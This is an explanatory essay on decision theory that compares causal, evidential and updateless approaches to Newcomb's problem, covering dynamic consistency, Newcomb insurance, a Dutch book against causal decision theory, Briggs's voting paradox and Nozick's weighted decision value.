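A causally dominated act is never ratifiable. If A causally dominates B, then A has the higher causal expected value whatever the agent believes about the states, even when she is certain she will choose B. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates the only alternative, so it is the only ratifiable act, however good the predictor is.

An agent can therefore respect both demands whenever some act is ratifiable, but sometimes none is. In Death in Damascus, the other city looks better whichever one she settles on. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that, given some minimal assumptions, this kind of instability follows from the sure-thing principle, a close relative of dominance that orthodox CDT satisfies. Suppose that the agent has no influence on whether it rains, and that two acts are equally rational on the supposition that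 it stays dry. Under the principle, she should then rank the acts as she would on the supposition that it rains.

### The conflict with dynamic consistency

Suppose that the agent hears about the boxes on Monday, a perfect predictor examines her on Tuesday, and she chooses on Wednesday. Four premises then lead to a contradiction:

1. An agent should never choose a causally dominated act.
2. The best plan is the one that would have the best causal consequences if she adopted it and carried it out.
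3. If nothing unexpected has happened, she should carry out the plan she earlier ranked best.
4. Her plan on Monday influences the forecast, and her act on Wednesday does not.

On Monday, a plan to take one box is worth $1,000,000, because it would lead the predictor to fill the opaque box. A plan to take both is worth $1,000. The second premise therefore ranks the one-box plan first, and the third requires her to carry it out. But by Wednesday she can no longer influence what is in the box, so taking both boxes dominates taking one, which the first premise therefore forbids.

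A perfect predictor would foresee any last-minute switch. If an agent knows on Monday that she will follow causal dominance and take both boxes on Wednesday, she also knows that planning to take one box won't get her the million unless something forces her to keep to the plan. CDT would have her pay any price below $999,000 for a device that did so, a fee that someone able to carry out the plan without the device would save.

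Each of the main views gives up at least one premise:

| View | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| **CDT** | Carrying out the plan she earlier ranked best |
| **Spencer and Wells** | Causal dominance as a general rule, and also carrying out the plan, since they still recommend both boxes |
| **EDT** | Causal dominance, which EDT replaces with dominance across probabilistically independent states |
| **FDT and UDT** | Causal dominance, because the forecast depends on her decision function or policy |
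| **Spohn** | The claim that nothing she decides on Wednesday influenced the forecast |
| **Neal** | The same claim, if the predictor simulates her and she may be the simulation |
| **Kment** | Causal dominance, if the past and the laws determine her act |

Rejecting causal dominance does not guarantee dynamic consistency. An evidential decision theorist who plans to take one box carries out the plan if the box is opaque but abandons it if the box is transparent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that before seeing the contents, she would pay to commit herself to taking one box, just as a causal decision theorist would before the predictor examines her.

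The fourth premise is also false for some perfect predictors. If the predictor checks only the agent's age, her plan does not affect the forecast. CDT then recommends taking both boxes on both Monday and Wednesday, so its advice is consistent.

Even where the conflict arises, a causal theorist can explain that her advice changes because she can no longer influence what is in the box once the predictor has examined her. An evidentialist can give a similar explanation when the box is transparent, since her choice is no longer evidence about the contents once she has seen them. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both explanations. A stronger objection to CDT would need a case in which its advice changes even though nothing relevant happens between the two choices.

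### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed proposed such a case, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After the agent has chosen, but before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must bet on the forecast. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her combined winnings are:

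| | Forecast one box | Forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet that the forecast was right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet that it was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet that it was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet that it was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

She trusts the predictor, so when she bets later, CDT will recommend betting that the forecast was right. Knowing this, she treats her earlier choice as one between the first and third rows. Either choice can be stable, because each is worth more than the other if she is sure she will make it. If she is sure she will take one box, taking one is worth $125 and taking both is worth $25. If she is sure she will take both, taking both is worth $25 and taking one would lose her $75.

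But she would do better with a different pair of choices. The fourth row pays $50 more than the first in both columns, and the second row pays $50 more than the third. CDT therefore leads her to perform a sequence of acts that another sequence causally dominates, and she can see this before she starts.

The simplest reason to take both of Newcomb's boxes is that nobody should choose an act if she knows that a particular alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. Since CDT violates the sequential version, Ahmed calls the original principle "completely unmotivated".

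Schwarz denies that the two principles have the same support. On this view, an agent should make the most of what she can control, which is only her present choice, and should treat her future acts like another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the agent in the first stage cannot ensure that she bets against the predictor in the second, because by then she will no longer want to.

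Nor does she lose money. With a perfect predictor, an agent who takes one box and bets that the forecast was right wins $125, while an agent who carried out the dominating sequence would lose $25. Newcomb insurance therefore tests the causal theorist's reasons without making her poorer. (Schwarz's own version of CDT favours the best of the stable options, so it recommends one-boxing here.)

Schwarz's reply saves the single-act principle, but it means that dynamic consistency can fail. If the agent had to make both choices at once, both of the pairs she might actually choose would be dominated. If she chooses and then bets a minute later, one of those pairs becomes rational, even though she has learned nothing and her desires haven't changed. Schwarz accepts this result and doubts that it is a flaw. Someone who regards the two choices as parts of a single decision will find that hard to believe.

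### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which following CDT does cost money. A seller offers two opaque boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer's gains are as follows:

| | Predicted the first box | Predicted the second box | Predicted neither |
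|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy the first box** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buy the second box** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buy neither** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both parties believe the prediction is right with probability 0.75, so the box the buyer picks has only a 25% chance of containing the money. Buying a box yields an average of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT recommends a purchase, for much the same reason that it recommends a box against the Frustrater. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted the first box, the second or neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. CDT therefore values at least one box at 0.5 × 3 − 1, a gain of 50 cents. It assigns that value without using the seller's accuracy, which determines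 what the buyer can really expect:

| Accuracy of the seller | Average gain from a purchase | CDT's value for the better-looking box |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | $0.50 | At least $0.50 |
| **75%** | −$0.25 | At least $0.50 |
| **100%** | −$1.00 | At least $0.50 |

If the seller predicts perfectly, the buyer knows that whichever box she buys will be empty, but CDT still recommends buying one. This makes the offer a *Dutch book*, a set of choices that guarantees a loss for anyone who follows a given theory.

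With an imperfect seller, an extra step makes the loss certain. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she promises not to make the offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows that otherwise she will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT has her pay. She loses 20 cents for certain, though she could have lost nothing by refusing to deal with the seller on both days. By the same reasoning, the buyer would pay a perfect seller anything up to a dollar.

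A causalist cannot explain this the way she explained the change of advice in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction was already in place on Monday and nothing happens before Tuesday to alter the buyer's influence over the boxes. The only change is that the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as a predictable event on Monday and as an open choice on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that even an agent who used EDT on Monday would pay the fee if she expected to use CDT the next day. The fault therefore seems to lie in Tuesday's decision.

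The offer is also more troubling than the objection that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. A two-boxer can reply that she never had the chance to win a million, but here the buyer could have walked away without losing anything. The seller profits by seeking out causal decision theorists.

### Causalist replies

The seller can make a profit with any accuracy above 50%, which answers a causalist who doubts that any seller could predict her well enough. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. By CDT's calculation, buying one of them then has an expected gain of at least 10 cents, but a purchase loses 12 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, the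 seller can predict it perfectly by reading its source code.

Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes would help if the seller could not foresee the result, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the better-looking box. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin toss, which makes randomising worse than buying nothing.

Ratifiability doesn't help the buyer either, because none of her three options is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will buy neither, both look full.

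A causalist might adopt a policy version of CDT, in which the agent does on Tuesday what she would have wanted to commit herself to on Monday. She then refuses to pay the 20 cents, because a policy of buying nothing leaves her 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller predicted. This avoids the certain loss, but because the seller predicted her choice on Sunday, she still expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying one of the boxes. She buys it on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. The policy version's advice can also depend on an irrelevant earlier decision. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she evaluates policies from the time of her first decision, she should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she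 should take both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions instead of one. The first box is probably empty under one distribution, and the second is probably empty under another. The buyer judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If each box has an 80% chance of being empty under its worst distribution, she values each purchase at 0.2 × 3 − 1, or −$0.40, and buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem, she still takes both boxes, which are worth at least $1,000 however pessimistic she is. This theory obeys causal dominance and avoids the loss.

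The offer therefore counts against CDT's formula more than against the dominance principle. Neither purchase dominates buying nothing, because each loses a dollar in one column. A two-boxer who recommends the envelope in the Frustrater case can recommend buying nothing here for similar reasons. But the repaired theory is still dynamically inconsistent. Before a perfect predictor examines her, the agent would prefer a plan to take one box to the plan she will carry out.

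Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents another decision in which CDT seems to lead to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty. CDT appears to give different advice depending on whether the agent settles everything at once or decides step by step, and its advice can also seem to change when she gains an option she will not take. Gallow argues that causalists can avoid these inconsistencies by taking more care over when a choice among a few options counts as part of a larger decision. This argument addresses one kind of exploitation but does not restore the plan to take one box.

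### Choosing a theory

The conflict over self-endorsement has the same form as the conflict over plans, with a theory in place of the plan. Consider again the agent who can adopt a new theory at noon, and suppose that she faces two Newcomb problems, one with a perfect predictor that examined her at eleven and one with a perfect predictor that will examine her at one. If *q* is her credence that the first predictor left a million, CDT values the candidates as follows:

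| Theory adopted at noon | Forecast made at eleven | Forecast made at one |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **EDT** | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000 |
| **Take one box only if the forecast comes after noon** | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The theory in the last row is worth $1,000 more than EDT and $999,000 more than CDT. CDT therefore recommends replacing itself with a theory that will choose a causally dominated act in the afternoon. The same is true of any theory that forbids such acts and ranks possible successors by what adopting them would cause.

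FDT avoids this conflict because it treats both forecasts as depending on the output of the agent's decision function. The agent has no reason to adopt a theory that treats forecasts made before noon differently.

A causalist may deny that a correct theory of choice must recommend its own adoption. Adopting a theory is an act with its own consequences, and someone might reward people for adopting a false one. If a billionaire offered a fortune to anyone who became superstitious, it could be rational to take lessons in superstition even though superstition itself is irrational. Likewise, a causalist can use CDT to conclude that an agent should become a one-boxer and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake.

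The reply is reasonable, since no theory that ranks successors by their results can endorse itself in every situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that for any decision theory, one can imagine a problem that rewards agents just for using a different one. If the reward depends on which theory an agent holds at one o'clock, an agent with any other theory has reason to switch at noon. Self-endorsement is a fair demand only if it excludes such problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not yet found a formal definition of the fair problems that would remain.

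Newcomb's problem does not seem to be like the billionaire's prize, because the predictor rewards everyone who will take one box, whatever their theory. CDT's failure there therefore counts against it more than failing to win the billionaire's prize does. But even a bad theory can easily endorse itself. A theory that always recommends keeping one's current theory and otherwise taking the option on the left would do so, and nobody should follow it.

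### Future selves as voters

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats a decision as an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves. Each available act has one voter, the self who has chosen that act and updated her beliefs on that choice. Each voter ranks the acts by what would have happened if she had chosen them.

Briggs asks whether any decision rule can satisfy two conditions. The *Pareto* condition requires the rule to rank one act above another if every future self prefers the first. *Self-sovereignty* requires the ranking of two acts to depend only on the preferences of the two selves who would perform them. When the agent compares tea with coffee, for instance, it shouldn't matter what she would think if she had ordered juice.

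In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box believes she could have had $1,001,000, and the self who took both is glad to have the $1,000. Both prefer two-boxing, so the Pareto condition requires it. More generally, if an act causally dominates another, every future self will prefer it, so any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition also respects causal dominance. Self-sovereignty causes no difficulty in Newcomb's problem because there are only two selves.

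With three acts, the conditions can conflict. Suppose that a perfect predictor has arranged the following payoffs:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Choose C** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each future self is certain that the predictor foresaw her act, so she ranks the acts by the payoffs in her own column. The impossibility follows in three steps:

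1. The selves who chose A and B both prefer A to B. If the self who chose C agreed with them, the Pareto condition would rank A above B. By self-sovereignty, her opinion makes no difference, so A ranks above B in any case.
2. The selves who chose B and C both prefer B to C. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C.
3. The selves who chose C and A both prefer C to A, so C ranks above A.

No ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so a rule that always ranks the acts must violate at least one condition. CDT violates self-sovereignty. If the agent is 90% sure that she will choose C and splits the remaining 10% equally between A and B, CDT assigns A a value of 0.15 and B a value of 1.85. It therefore ranks B above A, although she would prefer A to B after choosing either. EDT's comparison of two acts does not depend on the third self, but EDT violates the Pareto condition by recommending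 one box in Newcomb's problem.

Briggs also applies the argument to benchmark theory, Ralph Wedgwood's proposal to score each act in each state against a standard for that state. EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all have counterexamples, and Briggs concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want. But the conflict may be rare, because in most decisions all the future selves have the same preferences. Briggs uses the tickle defence to argue that all three theories work well in a wide range of such cases.

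Readers on LessWrong raised several objections in *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*. One asked whether knowing how strong the preferences are would remove the problem, as it does for some voting paradoxes. It wouldn't, because the three steps still work if each self reports exactly how much she values every act. Another objected that an agent shouldn't trust the votes of selves whose preferences a choice has distorted, such as the self who has become addicted to a drug. But Briggs discusses choices that change what the agent believes, not what she wants.

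A better reply for a causalist is to reject self-sovereignty. If the agent is nearly certain that she will choose C, she has good evidence that the payoffs in the third column are the real ones, and may see no reason to ignore them when comparing A with B. The theorem shows only that if she wants to respect causal dominance in every case, she must let her present expectations about a third act affect how she compares the other two.

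### Choices that are bound to look bad

Evidentialists also face an impossibility result. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part estimates how likely the decision-making part is to choose each option. A choice is bad if, by the agent's beliefs, another option has a higher expected reward, with each expectation conditional on that option being chosen. Hoang proves that, for any number *n*, there is a problem with *n* options in which the agent must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a bad choice.

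Suppose there are *n* boxes and a predictor knows the agent's credence that she will take each one. The predictor puts a reward in the first box for which this credence is 1/*n* or less and leaves the others empty. There must be such a box, because the credences would otherwise add up to more than 1. The agent can work out which box it is, so she knows that taking any other would get her nothing. But her credence that she will take the box with the reward is at most 1/*n*.

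If there are three boxes and her credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is in the second box, so she believes there is a 70% chance she will take an empty one. With ten boxes, the chance would be at least 90%, whatever her credences were.

The proof assumes that she gives every option a positive probability, so that all the conditional expectations are defined. The result still holds if there is a little doubt about whether the predictor knows her credences. It does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because rewards in that model cannot depend on how confident the agent is about its own acts.

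Hoang concludes that a decision procedure can choose the option with the best conditional expectation in some problems, but that no procedure can guarantee doing so in all of them. The agent in the example can still take the second box and collect the reward, but she cannot have been confident beforehand that she would, since the predictor would then have put the reward elsewhere. So no theory can guarantee an agent both the right choice and advance confidence that she will make it. The theorem gives no reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because Hoang's predictor responds to the agent's beliefs about her act, whereas Newcomb's responds to the act itself.

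### Weighing the two kinds of expected value

If no theory satisfies every demand, an agent might try to give each some weight. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, proposed that she maximise "decision value", which combines both kinds of expected value. In the notation used here, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1,

DV(A) = *w* × EEV(A) + (1 − *w*) × CEV(A).

Nozick added a third term for what an act symbolises. This term drops out if the agent cares only about money. He thought that both kinds of reason are legitimate and that the weights reflect their force, not the agent's doubt about which theory is correct.

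The proposal explains why the size of the visible prize seems to matter. Let *x* be the amount in the transparent box. With a perfect predictor,

DV(one box) − DV(both boxes) = 1,000,000*w* − *x*.

An agent with *w* = 0.5 takes one box if the visible prize is below $500,000 and both if it is above. Many people also feel more drawn to taking one box when it means leaving $1 behind than when it means leaving $900,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes in each case, while EDT recommends taking one.

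With the usual $1,000, a weight *w* of just over 0.001 on EDT is enough for one-boxing. The compromise does not reconcile the two demands, because the agent chooses a causally dominated act if *w* is above 0.001 and abandons the plan she would have made before the forecast if it is below. Averaging does not help in the transparent version either, because once she sees the million, taking the extra thousand has the higher value under both theories and therefore under any weighted average of them.

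The compromise can also share CDT's problems. Each box from a perfect seller has an evidential value of −$1, and the box with the higher causal value has a causal value of at least 50 cents. If *w* is the weight on evidential value, that box's decision value is at least 0.5 − 1.5*w*, which is positive when *w* is below a third. An agent with such a weight therefore buys a box that she knows will be empty. Borchert and Spencer's case, in which no weighted average selects the free envelope, also counts against the proposal.

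### Separate standards for acts and policies

Another compromise is to apply causal dominance to acts and dynamic consistency to policies. The rational act in front of the boxes is then to take both, even though the best policy is to take one. MacAskill expresses a view of this sort in his critique of FDT, and according to Demski's *coherent care*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar one. On this view, UDT and the older theories answer different questions, so their advice does not conflict.

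A goalkeeper's best policy may be to dive left half the time, even if diving left was a mistake on a particular kick. The same distinction between judging a policy and judging a single act explains why many two-boxers wish they had been one-boxers.

Demski objects that an agent's beliefs, desires and available acts at a single moment of choice are not enough to define a decision problem. On Demski's definition, the problem must also specify how her decision procedure affects the rest of the situation. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor considers what she would do on seeing the boxes, so her procedure determines both the prediction and what she actually does.

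Demski argues that we need the larger definition to tell whether an agent could face a problem. Suppose a follower of CDT hears that smoking is correlated with a lesion. If she knows that all CDT followers will smoke, she can't also believe that smoking is evidence of the lesion among people like her. Her beliefs at the moment of choice may be coherent, but they don't match what would happen if she faced the problem. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* if the beliefs it gives an agent match what happens when her procedure runs. Once we judge procedures by their average results in calibrated problems, one-boxing is better in the transparent version, and there is no separate question about the act.

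Demski's other objection is that good advice should not set an agent's decisions against each other. For Demski, an agent is a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, much as a shark's heart and skin belong to one animal because they serve common purposes. But the separate standards recommend that Parfit's hitchhiker be someone who will pay the driver, and then recommend that she keep the money.

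Demski grants that this approach has a drawback. An updateless agent needs a prior that weights each possible situation by how much it matters, while CDT and EDT need only her current beliefs (and, for CDT, her beliefs about causes). Demski also allows that agents whose decisions at different times do not share a purpose may have good reason to update.

A two-boxer can keep her standard for acts despite both objections. She can agree that one-boxing procedures earn more on average but deny that the average matters once the predictor has filled the box. The appeal to shared purpose is harder for her to dismiss, since the hitchhiker wants the same things in the desert and in town. But Schwarz's reply to Ahmed also applies here. If the hitchhiker can control only what she does now, her earlier need for a trustworthy disposition gives her no reason to pay. To reject that reply, Demski has to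 show that decisions made at different times belong to one agent in a way that two prisoners' decisions do not.

The separate standards also leave the original question open. Someone facing the boxes must still choose, and she can know that one-boxing is the best policy and two-boxing the best act without knowing which standard to follow. If she follows the standard for acts, she gives up dynamic consistency, as CDT does, and if she follows the standard for policies, she gives up causal dominance.
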